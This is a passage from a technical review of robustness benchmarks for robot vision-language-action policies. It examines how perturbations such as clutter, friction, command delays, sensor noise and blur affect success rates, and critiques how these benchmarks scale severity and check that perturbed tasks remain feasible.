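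Using new images more often doesn't reliably help either. Across five runtime changes, average success was 21.6% when the policies carried out a whole chunk of planned movements before using a new image, 24.1% when they used one halfway through the chunk, and 19.2% when they used one after an eighth of it.

### Recovery after a change

Policies recover well from a failed grasp. When the simulator held the gripper open on the first attempt, the five policies in the table still completed 86 to 95% of the tasks. After a failed grasp, the object stays close to its original position, so nearly the same movement works the second time. Recovering from losing the object is harder, because it ends up in a new place.

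*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested three ways of helping a policy after a runtime change. The table gives the success rate with each, in percent, averaged over all 20 changes.

| Policy | No help | Return the arm to its earlier pose | Pause the arm | Replay a recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 92.7 | 49.7 |
| Cosmos Policy | 72.2 | 74.7 | 98.2 | 49.2 |
| FastWAM | 70.1 | 69.7 | 94.4 | 49.2 |
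| OpenVLA-OFT | 64.6 | 33.0 | 48.9 | 23.8 |
| Anchor-Align | 61.6 | 62.5 | 89.7 | 44.8 |

The gains from pausing look too large. With a pause, π0.5 succeeds in 93.8% of episodes in which the target moved and 91.3% of those with an obstacle, compared with 50.4% and 21.1% without a pause. Waiting might let a temporary obstacle disappear, but it can't put a moved target back. The paper doesn't explain the gains, but perhaps some of the changes never took effect in the paused episodes, or were undone before the arm moved again. OpenVLA-OFT's results also look odd, since it succeeds in about 49% of paused episodes whatever the change. Until someone explains these figures, they are weak evidence that pausing helps a robot recover.

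For π0.5, replaying recorded movements succeeds in at least 95% of episodes under nine of the 20 runtime changes. These include new lighting, camera faults and a reworded instruction, none of which moves anything that matters to the task. A robot that ignored its cameras could pass these nine tests, so they measure whether a change distracts the policy. Replay nearly always fails when the target moves or the robot loses the object, so those tests require the robot to adapt.

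### Combinations that are hard to believe

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also covers 20 combinations of two or three perturbations. It compares each with the most harmful of its parts, using

Δ(C) = p(C) − min p(c)

where p(C) is the success rate under the whole combination and p(c) the rate under one of its parts. This is a weak test, because two perturbations that cause failures independently will also give a negative value, as the paper acknowledges.

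One of its main examples combines a new object colour with a change to how objects fit together. The second change alters the shape of an object or container and the position from which the object has to enter the container. The five policies have success rates of 69.6% to 99.2% under either change alone, but only 9.2% to 12.9% under both. For π0.5, multiplying the separate effects predicts a success rate of 69%, but the measured rate is 12.5%.

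A fault in the combined scenes is at least as likely an explanation as the collapse of robustness that the paper reports. A policy that always completed one of the eight tasks and never completed the other seven would score 12.5%. It would be a remarkable coincidence if five differently built policies fell to almost the same level because of a colour change that barely affects them on its own. The same pattern appears in two more combinations that include the change of fit. The team's six rounds of video review covered its 1,648 perturbed tasks, but the paper doesn't describe a similar review of the combinations.

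In another pair, an object blocking the place where the robot should put something reduces success to between 15.3% and 21.4% alone, but success rises to between 60.0% and 80.8% when the simulator also displaces the robot's joints. A second disturbance shouldn't help that much, so the object was probably less of an obstacle in the combined version. The pairwise results from LIBERO-Plus are less dramatic but much better evidence about how perturbations combine.

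### Obstacles in the way from the start

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) also puts obstacles in the robot's way, but they are in place before the episode begins and never move by themselves. Earlier benchmarks mostly added distractors that changed the camera image without blocking the arm. In RoboPRO, a program places obstacles at least 5 centimetres apart inside the space that the arm sweeps through in a demonstration. About 70% are tall objects such as bottles and plant pots. The policy has to find a way around the obstacles as well as avoid being distracted by them.

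The benchmark has 80 tasks for a two-armed robot in four furnished rooms. Sixty need a single skill, such as putting a mouse on its pad, and 20 combine two to four skills. The benchmark can also add visual, language and object perturbations to the clutter.

The table gives the size of the loss for three VLAs. X-VLA is a model designed to work with different kinds of robot.

| Policy | Drop in success with clutter |
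|---|---|
| π0 | 13 points |
| X-VLA | 10 points |
| π0.5 | 9 points (from 70% to 61%) |

Li and colleagues write that clutter can "drastically reduce success", which seems strong for losses of this size. But all three policies are perturbation-trained, since half of their 16,000 demonstrations contained clutter, with the same range of 6 to 15 obstacles as the test. The losses therefore show how difficult clutter remains after training on it, and are little evidence of how a policy would perform without that training. RVT, which had never trained with distractors, lost far more to them in The Colosseum.

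RoboPRO also records how the robot completes a task, which an ordinary success rate leaves out. An episode counts as a collision if an object other than the target moves by more than 1 centimetre or turns by more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with a force above 10 newtons. The "hard success rate" is then the average of

G · (1 − C)

where G is 1 if the task succeeded and C is 1 if there was a collision. A robot that delivers an apple but knocks over a bottle on the way has an ordinary success and a hard failure. The thresholds allow the light contact that is hard to avoid on a crowded table. But the measure treats a cup pushed 2 centimetres the same as one knocked to the floor, so a low hard success rate doesn't by itself show that a policy is dangerous.

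## Changing physics, robot state and motor commands

The perturbations covered so far mostly change a policy's visual or text inputs. Testers can also change how the world and the robot respond, for example by making an object heavier, delaying the arm's movements or corrupting the robot's readings of its own position. Such tests are much rarer. LIBERO-Plus does not vary friction or mass. Pumacay and colleagues describe The Colosseum as the first benchmark of its kind to change physical properties, but they report friction and mass scores for only four of its 20 tasks.

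### Why friction and mass are hard to test

A policy can't observe friction or weight before contact, and most policies in these benchmarks also lack touch sensing.

Another is that a physical change often has no effect until it crosses a threshold. When a gripper with two fingers lifts an object, each finger presses with a force N, and friction at each finger can support a weight of up to μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The grasp holds if

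2μN ≥ mg

where m is the object's mass and g is 9.81 m/s². An object of 0.2 kg weighs 1.96 newtons. If μ is 1.0, each finger has to press with at least 0.98 newtons, and if μ falls to 0.75, the minimum rises to 1.31 newtons. A gripper that presses with 10 newtons holds the object in both cases, and would only drop it if μ fell below about 0.1. As friction falls, the success rate should therefore stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly.

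Joint damping, which resists movement in proportion to speed, has a similar threshold. Doubling the damping of a drawer's slide doubles the force needed to open it at the same speed, but a position-controlled arm pushes harder until it reaches its force limit.

Simulators also only approximate contact. *Objectives as Policies* (2026) took robot programs that had succeeded in simulation and ran them on a real arm, where 32 of 40 attempts succeeded. The gripper held a 3D-printed cup securely in simulation, but the cup slipped when the real robot made the same motion. The team suspects that the simulator's friction values, which a vision-language model had estimated, were far from the real ones. The simulator also treated every object as rigid. A simulation score for changed friction is therefore less trustworthy than one for a new tablecloth, which depends mostly on how well the simulator renders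 images.

### Friction and mass in The Colosseum and later suites

The Colosseum draws friction coefficients from 0.75 to 1.0, the same range as in the grasp example. Over this range, the force needed to hold an object changes by only a third, so few grasps should fail because of it. The friction tests use tasks in which something slides, but when an arm drags a block, more friction mainly requires the arm to pull harder.

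R3M, MVP and VoxPoser complete none of the four tasks even without a perturbation, so Pumacay and colleagues call their physical results inconclusive. PerAct and RVT also fail almost completely at two of the tasks, hitting a ball with a hockey stick and wiping a desk. The table shows the success rates of PerAct and RVT, in percent, on the other two tasks.

| Task | Policy | Clean | New friction | New mass |
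|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag a block with a stick | PerAct | 36 | 12 | 24 |
| Drag a block with a stick | RVT | 84 | 88 | 88 |
| Scoop up a block with a spatula | PerAct | 76 | 64 | 64 |
| Scoop up a block with a spatula | RVT | 80 | 72 | 68 |

The largest drop, from 36% to 12%, is from nine successes to three in 25 episodes. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten. PerAct also scores 12% on this task with a recoloured table or new lighting. Pumacay and colleagues suggest that RVT handles physical changes better because it predicts keypoints more robustly, but two tasks with 25 episodes per condition are too little evidence to support this explanation.

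The benchmark varies mass most widely, from 1 to 15 (presumably kilograms), in the task of sliding a block to a target. That test might well have crossed a threshold, but the results include no mass score for it.

Colosseum V2 drops the friction and mass perturbations. Its "action" perturbations change the size of objects and their starting poses. Changing the size of the target object had a neutral or positive effect, which Morgan and colleagues attribute to larger objects often being easier to handle, as when a robot scoops up a bigger banana. They say their rigid-body simulation doesn't capture some effects, including uncertain friction and compliance (how far things give way under force).

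*DynamicVLA* (2026), which trains a VLA to handle moving objects, varies friction from 0.5 to 1.5 in its training data. Its disturbance test uses scripted pushes and collisions that never occur in training.

*Think Less, Act Early* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 85.6% of episodes with changed joint friction, 82.3% with changed lighting and 72.1% with delayed observations. The paper calls its test set LIBERO+, but the factors it changes don't match those in LIBERO-Plus, so these figures warrant some caution.

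### LIBERO-MOR

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest test of this kind, applying 22 perturbations to the 40 standard LIBERO tasks. Ten affect vision, four affect language, three affect proprioception, three affect the commands sent to the arm and two affect the environment.

Each perturbed episode has one perturbation, applied at one of three strengths. It is paired with a clean episode that has the same task and starting state, so differences in object placement can't explain a change in success. With five seeds per task, there are 13,200 perturbed and 200 clean episodes per model, or 93,800 episodes across all seven models.

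Relative robustness, averaged over the models, is 73.8% for perturbations to the environment, 60.8% for commands, 56.4% for language, 55.4% for vision and 54.0% for proprioception. The next table shows four of the individual perturbations.

| Perturbation | Mildest to strongest setting | Mean relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped commands | 5% to 20% of commands replaced with no movement | 70.2% |
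| Object friction and mass | Each multiplied by 0.8–1.25, widening to 0.5–2.0 | 69.7% |
| Delayed commands | 1 to 5 steps late | 47.7% |
| Noise in the gripper-pose reading | Typical errors of 1 to 5 cm and 5° to 15° | 39.1% |

The results for individual models make it doubtful that physics matters a lot, despite the 69.7% for friction and mass. The table below gives success rates, in percent, for five of the seven models. TBD-VLA generates actions by filling in masked blocks of a sequence. "Faint noise" is the mildest image noise in the benchmark, with a typical size of 1% of the brightness range. The other perturbed scores are averages over the three strengths.

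| Model | Clean | Faint noise | Friction and mass | Dropped commands | Delayed commands | Noisy gripper pose | Missing proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 70.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 64.5 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 29.2 | 33.7 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 57.0 | 55.3 | 53.2 | 33.5 | 27.3 | 53.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 66.8 | 65.7 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 61.8 |
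| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 36.0 |

Barely visible noise lowers success by 22 to 30 points. Such a large drop is hard to believe, and it suggests that part of the loss in most perturbed episodes has a common cause unrelated to the perturbation itself.

The time limit is one possible cause. LIBERO-MOR stops episodes after 220 steps, whereas *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) lists LIBERO's usual limits as 280 steps for Spatial and Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. A quarter of the episodes are Long tasks, so failing all of them would lower the success rate by about 25 points. But the limit would explain the gap only if the clean episodes had more time, and Chen and colleagues describe a single protocol for both. The limit also can't explain why π0.5 succeeds in 93% of episodes with five extra objects on the table.

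With friction and mass changed, these five models score between 5 points lower and 3 points higher than they do with faint noise. The true effect of physics is therefore probably small, as the grasp calculation predicts. Even if friction halves and mass doubles, the force needed to hold the 0.2 kg object rises only from 0.98 to 3.92 newtons. Success also hardly depends on the size of the change.

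### Why delayed commands do more harm than dropped ones

The unexplained loss matters less when comparing two perturbations. In all seven models, delaying commands does more harm than dropping some of them.

LIBERO's commands are relative movements, so replacing one with no movement just makes the arm pause for a step. Suppose the arm moves 1 centimetre per step and the policy makes a new plan every ten steps. If a fifth of the commands go missing, the arm ends up about 2 centimetres short. The next image shows the arm's actual position and the next plan can make up the distance, so the missing commands mostly cause a delay.

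With a delay of five steps, five old commands have not yet run when the policy receives a new image. The policy plans from the arm's position in that image, but the old commands move the arm another 5 centimetres before the new plan starts. This happens with every new plan, so the arm keeps overshooting.

*LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of faults in a robot's hardware setup, tested delays of one to eight steps, or 50 to 400 milliseconds. In a pilot experiment, a 400-millisecond delay cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%, the worst result of any fault the team measured. In *Right Goal, Wrong Body* (2026), the same delay cut π0.5's success rate from 99% to 19% on eight LIBERO tasks. These results fit those of LIBERO-Pro2.0, where a change to command timing caused nearly every policy to fail.

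The tasks in *LIBERO-RIG* were still possible under delay, since replayed movements that compensated for it solved every delay condition. *LIBERO-RIG* nevertheless leaves delay out of the benchmark, commenting that "Destructive is not the same as fair to ask." The objection is reasonable because a single image doesn't show that the arm is responding late. A policy would need to remember its recent commands and compare them with what the arm did. But real robots have delays, so the result still matters to anyone who wants to use these policies.

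Another kind of delay is the time a policy takes to compute its next plan. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested computing delays of up to 250 milliseconds and found that they mainly matter when the target is moving. With a target moving at 10 centimetres per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds lowered success at setting an object down from 71.5% to 40.5%, and success at grasping from 86.5% to 74.0%. The target moves only 1 centimetre in that time, so setting down must require considerable precision.

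A computing delay probably does little harm when the target is stationary, because the arm can keep following its previous plan, which is still valid. A delay in carrying out commands is worse because, when a new plan begins, the arm is not where the policy assumes it is.

### When the arm responds differently to the same command

A robot's low-level controller turns each command into forces. A common design is

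F = K_p · (x_target − x) − K_d · v

where x is the arm's position, v is its velocity and K_p and K_d are constants called gains. The proportional gain K_p determines how hard the arm pulls towards its target, and the damping gain K_d slows it down. If a steady load pulls on the arm with force F_load, the arm comes to rest F_load/K_p away from its target, so halving K_p doubles the error. A policy that learned with one set of gains may therefore miss with another, even if it sees everything correctly.

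*APEX* (2026) measured this by changing the gains without changing the policy. π0.5 succeeded in an average of 72.1% of episodes across 12 combinations of LIBERO-Spatial tasks and proportional gains. Adjusting the commands to compensate for the arm's tracking errors raised this to 97.9%. The same correction raised ACT's success rate on ManiSkill tasks from 27.4% to 40.6%, with both gains varied over 48 combinations.

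Larger changes can stop a policy from working at all. π0.5's success rate fell to 16% when *Right Goal, Wrong Body* tripled the controller gain and to 0% when it rotated all command directions by 90 degrees. The share of unsafe episodes also rose, from 9% to as much as 82%.

A fixed correction to the commands was enough to restore success in both cases. Delays need a correction that changes over time. The team's method used 50 seconds of random movements to learn how the arm responds, and it reached 98% success with a delay of 250 milliseconds.

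These corrections show that the policy still had a workable plan and that only the link between command and movement had changed. This failure differs from one where the arm goes to an object's old location, and it may be easier to fix, because engineers can measure how an arm responds without retraining the policy.

### False readings of the gripper's position

Noise in the gripper-pose reading is the second most harmful of LIBERO-MOR's 22 perturbations, after blocking part of the camera image. Removing proprioception altogether does much less harm to several VLAs. For example, π0.5 averages 70.8% success with missing readings and 49.2% with a noisy gripper pose. The harm from noise therefore does not necessarily mean that these models rely heavily on knowing where their gripper is.

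For some models, wrong state readings may be worse than none. If a reading puts the gripper 5 centimetres from its true position, a policy that relies on it will aim its next movement badly, whereas a policy that receives only zeros may use its camera images instead.

UniVLA doesn't fit this explanation. In LIBERO-Plus it took only images and an instruction, and in LIBERO-MOR its average success with missing readings is 53.7%, close to its score with faint image noise. But noise in the gripper pose cuts its success to 27.3%. A policy that doesn't use a reading shouldn't be affected by errors in it. Perhaps the noise also reaches the arm another way, such as through the software that converts the model's output into commands. Until someone checks this, the 39.1% figure is weak evidence about how much these models depend on proprioception.

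Average success falls to 33.7% for OpenVLA-OFT and 36.0% for TBD-VLA when readings are missing, so both models evidently depend on them.

### Control errors in VLA-GAUGE

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) divides perturbations into visual information, spatial structure and "control execution", which covers the robot's initial state and errors in carrying out commands, such as noise and delays. A perturbation can stay fixed for the whole episode, or its value can change at the start and after one third and two thirds of the time limit. The team accepted a value only after checking that it had the intended effect, kept the simulation stable and left the task's goal unchanged.

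Their main robustness results come from testing 12 VLAs under several perturbations at once. The R-Score measures how much of its unperturbed performance a model keeps, with 100 meaning no loss. The average R-Score was 16.5 when the perturbations came from one category and 2.9 when they came from all three and so always included a control error.

These scores are low partly because Xiao and colleagues selected the combinations for difficulty. They tried candidates on 18 scenarios with two reference models and kept those that did the most damage to both without reducing both to zero, so the scores are close to a worst case. It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the control errors, because the three-category combination changes the images and the spatial layout as well.

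## How strong a perturbation is, and whether the task can still be done

When VLA-GAUGE combined all three categories of perturbation, the average R-Score was 2.9 out of 100. That could mean that VLAs are very fragile, that the settings were extreme, or that some of the tasks had become impossible. To tell these apart, a tester needs a scale for severity and evidence that a policy with the same sensors and robot could still do the task.

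### Severity as a physical quantity

The simplest scale for perturbation strength uses physical parameters. Chen and colleagues give each perturbation in LIBERO-MOR three settings, such as a camera displacement of up to 1, 3 or 5 centimetres. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues limit how much a perturbed task may differ from the original. A tester can fix such settings before running any policy, so the settings don't change when better policies appear.

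A physical scale works best for comparing levels of a single perturbation. In LIBERO-MOR, level 3 means JPEG compression at quality 20 in one test and five late commands in another, and these are not necessarily equally strong. A limit on distance is also hard to apply across different perturbations, because distance is easy to define for the position of a bowl but much harder for the wording of an instruction.

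Levels of the same perturbation can also differ in kind. At the mildest level of LIBERO-MOR's missing-proprioception test, a tenth of the readings drop out and the previous reading replaces them. At the other two levels, half or all of the readings drop out and zeros replace them. Repeating the last reading is nearly harmless if the arm moves slowly, but a zero can be far from the true value.

A larger change isn't always a harder one. In Colosseum V2, enlarging the target often made a task easier, as with the banana that the robot scoops up. But enlarging an object can also make it harder to grasp. Suppose a gripper opens to 8 centimetres and has to close around a 6-centimetre cube, which leaves 1 centimetre to spare on each side. If the cube grows by 25%, the margin shrinks to 0.25 centimetres, and if it shrinks by 25%, the margin grows to 1.75 centimetres. Once the cube has grown by more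 than a third, it no longer fits. A scale based only on distance from the original size would give the 25% larger and 25% smaller cubes the same severity, even though the larger one is harder to grasp.

### Severity curves in LIBERO-MOR

LIBERO-MOR has three settings per perturbation, so it can show how quickly success falls as the perturbation gets stronger. The table gives relative robustness, in percent, from the mildest to the strongest setting. Most values come from dividing the success rates that Chen and colleagues report by each model's clean score.

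| Perturbation | Settings | π0.5 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Smear of 5, 9 or 15 pixels | 67.0 / 35.6 / 0.5 | 68.6 / 69.6 / 67.5 |
| Defocus blur | Spread of 0.5, 1.7 or 4 pixels | 74.7 / 27.8 / 0.0 | 72.3 / 72.8 / 58.1 |
| JPEG compression | Quality 90, 50 or 20 | 76.8 / 70.1 / 61.3 | 67.5 / 70.7 / 68.1 |
| Camera displaced | Up to 1 cm and 5°, 3 cm and 10°, or 5 cm and 15° | 70.6 / 47.4 / 32.5 | 69.6 / 65.4 / 51.8 |
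| Image partly blocked | 10%, 20% or 40% of the area | 63.9 / 46.4 / 22.2 | 54.5 / 44.0 / 19.9 |
| Missing proprioception | 10%, 50% or 100% of readings | 71.6 / 74.7 / 72.7 | 71.2 / 41.4 / 0.5 |
| Extra objects | 1, 3 or 5 | 77.8 / 84.5 / 95.9 | 82.2 / 82.7 / 92.1 |

The motion blur results show why a single average can mislead. π0.5 keeps about two thirds of its clean success under the mildest blur and almost none under the strongest, while TBD-VLA stays near 68% at every blur level. But when proprioception is missing, TBD-VLA's success collapses while π0.5's barely changes.

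The slope of each curve from one level to the next is better evidence of a perturbation's effect than the drop from the clean score to level 1. JPEG compression at quality 90 is hard to see, yet π0.5 loses 23% of its successes under it. This looks like the same unexplained loss that appears with faint image noise. TBD-VLA's relative robustness is around 70% in nearly all the mild tests, so its flat curve under motion blur probably means that blur does it no extra harm.

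The blur may also be stronger for some models than for others. Each model has its own adapter, which prepares images in the model's usual format. A 15-pixel smear covers about 7% of the width of a 224-pixel image but only 3% of a 512-pixel one. If the adapters supply images of different sizes before the blur is added, TBD-VLA could have had an easier test.

For nine of the 22 perturbations, π0.5's success rate rises at least once from one level to the next stronger one. With one extra object it succeeds in 75.5% of episodes, and with five it succeeds in 93%. Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals can come from chance or from changes that happen to help. A rise of 17.5 points is too large for chance with 200 episodes per level, and it's hard to see why more clutter would help. Until someone finds the cause, the extra-object results are weak evidence about how π0.5 handles clutter.

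### Severity as the number of models that fail

LIBERO-Plus rates a task's difficulty by how many of four models solve it. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA on every task in the final benchmark. Level 1 contains the tasks that all four solved, and the number falls by one per level, to none at level 5.

This puts different perturbations on a common scale. If a camera task and a lighting task are both at level 4, three of the four models failed each one. The scale also avoids the problem of the enlarged banana, because a change that makes a task easier usually moves it to a lower level.

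But the curves drawn from these levels are less informative than they seem. Fei and colleagues plot each model's success against the levels and describe the result as the effect of increasing perturbation intensity. By definition, the four reference models average exactly 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% success at the five levels, so their average would fall in the same straight line even if the levels had nothing to do with physical intensity.

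The levels also depend heavily on which models are in the reference set. UniVLA succeeds in only 1.8% of the final camera tasks, so at most about 29 of the 1,599 can be at level 1. A task that moves the camera back by 1% will probably be at level 2 or higher because UniVLA fails at it. If a model with a wrist camera replaced UniVLA, many of these tasks would drop a level without any change to the scene.

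A task's level also depends on chance, because each model attempts each task once. Suppose each of the four models has a 50% chance of solving a task. The chances that the task is placed at levels 1 to 5 are then 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Two equally hard tasks could therefore be placed at opposite ends of the scale.

Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, tested a newer model on the same levels. The model, also called SimpleMemVLA, is a VLA that receives up to the last 30 seconds of video along with the current images. It was fine-tuned only on clean LIBERO demonstrations.

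| Difficulty level | Number of tasks | SimpleMemVLA success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 1,644 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 2,202 | 88.1 |
| 3 | 2,094 | 83.4 |
| 4 | 1,886 | 74.3 |
| 5 (hardest) | 2,083 | 56.3 |

The levels carry over to a model outside the reference set, since its success rate falls from each level to the next. But it fails nearly a tenth of the tasks in the easiest level and solves more than half of those in the hardest, level 5. The roughly 1,170 level 5 tasks it solves had counted as unsolved but are clearly possible. The remaining 910 or so may be very hard or impossible, and the label "level 5" doesn't show which.

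The level names are also confusing because Fei and colleagues use L1 to L5 for the physical strength of image noise too. L1 Gaussian blur has a spread of 1 pixel and L5 a spread of 10. A task with L5 blur could still be rated difficulty level 2 if three of the reference models succeeded at it. Yin and colleagues group the physical strengths into three tiers and find that SimpleMemVLA's success falls from 100% to 76% under motion blur and from 93% to 39% under fog. These curves can be compared with those in LIBERO-MOR, at least in shape, but the curves over difficulty levels can't.

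VLA-GAUGE also uses model failure to rate difficulty. Xiao and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times with π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, the two models with the best scores on unperturbed tasks. A scenario is easy if both models succeed in at least 60% of episodes, medium if only one does, and hard if neither does. Fifty attempts make these labels much more stable than one attempt would.

The same two models then determine how strong each perturbation is. For a property u, such as the camera's distance, one of the selected values is

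v* = argmin R̄(u, v)

where R̄(u, v) is the average R-Score of the two models when u has the value v. In words, it is the value that hurts them most. Xiao and colleagues also select the value at which the two models differ most. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means the other ten models face settings chosen to trouble π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, which makes comparisons with those two slightly unfair.

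### How filtering lowers scores

Fei and colleagues also used model results to cut their candidate tasks from 14,000 to 10,030. They removed tasks that nearly every model solves, because those tasks don't separate good models from better ones.

Suppose there are 100 candidates, of which model A solves 80 and model B solves 50. The testers remove 30 tasks that both models solved. A now solves 50 of the remaining 70 tasks, or 71%, and B solves 20 of 70, or 29%. Neither model has changed, but A has lost 9 points and B has lost 21. In general, if a model's original score is s and the testers remove a share r of the tasks, all of which it had solved, its new score is

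s′ = (s − r) / (1 − r)

The gap between the two models grows from 30 to 43 points, which helps rank them, but A's 71% no longer estimates how often it would succeed under a typical perturbation from the original list. Clean LIBERO has no such filter, so subtracting a filtered score from a clean one overstates how much the perturbations reduce success.

Filtering can also favour newer models. A task is more likely to be removed if a reference model succeeded on it by luck, and more likely to stay if the model failed by bad luck. The reference models' scores from those attempts are therefore a little too low. This bias doesn't affect a newer model that wasn't used in the selection.

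In LIBERO-Plus the effect seems fairly small. OpenVLA-OFT averages 72.9% over the seven factors on the candidate tasks and scores 69.6% on the final set. If it had solved all 3,970 removed tasks, its final score would be about 62% by the formula. The published scores imply that it solved about 81% of the removed tasks, not much more than its 73% on all candidates. Much of the cut therefore probably came from the rebalancing between kinds of change that Fei and colleagues did after the filtering.

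These calculations assume that both sets of scores come from the same runs, which can't be true for at least one model. OpenVLA's scores imply about 88 successes on the 2,000 lighting candidates but about 92 on the 1,142 lighting tasks in the final set, and a subset can't contain more successes than the full set. Either the team ran the model again or the final set includes tasks that weren't among the candidates.

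### Checking that a task is still possible

A task can become impossible in two ways. The robot may be unable to carry it out, for example because the bowl is out of reach. Or the robot could carry it out, but its cameras and instruction no longer show what it has to do. Let J_state be the highest success rate possible for a policy that knows the exact position of everything, and J_obs the highest for a policy that gets only the images, readings and instruction. Then

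J_obs ≤ J_state

because a policy that knows everything could ignore the extra information. Most checks only test the right-hand side.

| Check | What a success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A scripted expert plans a new path | The arm can do the task in the changed scene | Whether the images show enough |
| Recorded actions still work | The old movements are still valid | Whether the images show enough |
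| The scene meets feasibility rules | The simulation starts and stays stable | Whether anything can complete the task |
| A person steers the arm | The arm can do the task under human control | Whether the policy sees as much as the person |
| Another policy succeeds | The task is possible with that policy's sensors | Whether the tasks it fails are possible |

The Colosseum uses the first check. Its scripted demonstrator adapts to moved and resized objects, which makes this the most useful automatic check for layout changes. But the demonstrator reads positions from the simulator and would succeed even in complete darkness, so the check can't detect when a visual change makes the task impossible for a policy that relies on cameras.

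Replaying recorded actions takes less work. Fei and colleagues did this to produce training data. They ran the movements from LIBERO's original demonstrations in scenes with new textures, lighting, camera positions or image noise, and kept the successful episodes. The movements don't depend on the images, so replay should nearly always work after a purely visual change. If it fails, the change has probably affected more than the scene's appearance. Replay gives more information when objects are added, because the arm may hit one of them.

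Replaying the recorded movements is the wrong way to check whether a task can still be done after the target has moved. If the bowl is 10 centimetres further left, the recorded movements will miss it even though the task is no harder. Fei and colleagues left changes of object pose out of their training data because they could not generate reliable demonstrations automatically. The data also lacks changes to the arm's starting state. For these two kinds of change, a failed replay is almost no evidence about whether the task can be done, and they are among the changes that reduce many VLAs' performance most.

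VLA-GAUGE requires each of its 268 parameter values to keep the simulation stable, leave the goal unchanged, and let the task "remain executable". LIBERO-Plus has a similar safeguard when it moves a target. If the instruction asks for the bowl next to the cookie box, the bowl stays next to the box. These rules exclude broken scenes and contradictory instructions, but they don't show that anyone has completed the task.

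Xiao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that some of the hardest scenarios can be completed. They picked 56 perturbed scenarios in which all 12 models had scored zero and set aside 45 for training. For each of the 45, they collected 50 successful episodes by automated replay. They also collected 50 for each of 21 of the 27 unperturbed scenarios that every model had failed, with a person steering the arm using a 3D mouse. So at least 66 of the 83 scenarios are physically possible. The other 17 became a test set, which didn't need demonstrations.

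This is a good reason not to treat a score of zero for every policy as proof that a task is impossible, but it doesn't fully justify the perturbations. One of the combinations shifts the camera image, which has no effect on replay but may be what makes a policy fail. Replay can also be repeated until it works, so we can't tell from 50 successes how many attempts were needed.

### When the images or the instruction no longer contain enough information

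An image from a displaced camera usually still contains the information needed for the task, even if the policy isn't given the camera's pose. The gripper and the bowl are often both visible, so a policy could track how the gripper moves in the image and steer it towards the bowl. A wrist camera provides a second way to do this.

The larger camera movements in LIBERO-Plus could still make some tasks impossible. At twice the original distance, an object covers only about a quarter as many pixels, and from the side a cabinet may hide the bowl behind it. Such cases are probably rare, because a version of OpenVLA-OFT that Fei and colleagues trained on perturbed demonstrations solves 92.8% of the camera tasks. At least that share is therefore possible with its two cameras, and the remaining 7% may be too. The ordinary version solves only 56.4%, so its failures mostly reflect the policy's own limits.

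It is less clear whether the task can still be done under occlusion. LIBERO-MOR's strongest setting covers 40% of the image with a polygon. If the polygon is placed at random, it has roughly a 40% chance of hiding any given small object, and the robot also needs to find where the object should go. No model whose full results are known exceeds 22% success at this setting, so the results don't show how well a perfect policy could do.

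Occlusion can also reward memorization. LIBERO's objects hardly move between episodes, so a policy that has memorized the bowl's usual position doesn't need to detect the bowl. A more cautious policy that reaches only after locating the bowl would score lower.

Removing information from the instruction causes the same difficulty. One of LIBERO-MOR's language perturbations deletes words that describe an object or its location, with a probability of up to 92% at the strongest setting, but keeps the original goal. In the Spatial suite, deleting "next to the plate" leaves it unclear which of the two bowls to pick up. A policy that relied on the instruction would have to guess, while one that recognizes the scene and repeats the task it learned there will choose correctly. π0.5 succeeds in 60.5% of episodes at the mildest setting and 64% at the two stronger ones, but this apparent robustness could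 easily come from ignoring the instruction.

Cases like these are still useful for testing whether a robot asks for help or stops safely, but a success rate counts either response as a failure.

### Faults in the released LIBERO-Plus tests

Even a solvable task can measure something other than what its label suggests. In six of the seven LIBERO-Plus factors (all but language), the official instruction ends with a tag that identifies the perturbation, such as "table 1". Yin and colleagues found this while evaluating SimpleMemVLA and passed the tags to the model unchanged. If another team removed the tags, its scores wouldn't be strictly comparable because the test would be slightly different.

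Because of the tags, a test of lighting or texture also changes the instruction. How much this matters depends on the policy. Wording has little effect on OpenVLA-OFT outside the Goal suite, and the policy loses only 4.7 points when the background changes. If Fei and colleagues ran their tests with the tags, the tags can't have lowered its score by much more than that, at least in the background tests. The tags are a greater concern for the π models because these tend to use a familiar instruction to look up a stored behaviour. Still, π0 loses only about 15 points under changes to lighting, background or noise.

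Plain OpenVLA is harder to judge. It loses 49.7 points when the instruction is reworded and at least 44.9 points under each of the other factors. The tags could therefore account for some of its large loss under new backgrounds, which had seemed to come from a difference in the fine-tuning method. Running the clean scenes with the tags attached would settle this and take little effort.

The released tasks also differ from those that Fei and colleagues describe in the paper.

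| Suite | In the paper | In the release |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2,293 | 2,402 |
| Object | 2,576 | 2,518 |
| Goal | 2,569 | 2,591 |
| Long | 2,592 | 2,519 |

Both columns add up to 10,030 tasks, with the same number for each factor. Weighting SimpleMemVLA's success rates in the four suites by the paper's task counts would change its total score of 78.4% by less than 0.1 points. But at least 131 tasks must differ, so a new model and the models in the paper may not have attempted exactly the same tasks.

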